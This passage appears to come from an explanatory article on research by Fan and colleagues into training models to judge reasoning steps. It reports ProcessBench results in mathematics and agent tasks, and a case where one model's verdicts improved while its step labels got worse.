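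The experiments broadly fit the conditions. In mathematics, where the steps usually determine the answer, training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised the ProcessBench score of a 4-billion-parameter model without built-in long reasoning from 63.8 to 77.7. In agent tasks, the steps are less closely tied to the outcome, because a task can fail for lack of an action even if every action taken was valid. Accuracy at finding the first error in these tasks rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average for three models, and one model got 3.2 points worse on a question-answering task.

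The model mentioned earlier, whose step labels got worse while its verdicts improved, was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both. Fan and colleagues suspect that the weaker model learned a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions. They suggest stopping training when accuracy on answers levels off and the assessments start to get shorter. This requires no step labels, and it reduced the decline in step-label quality in their experiments.
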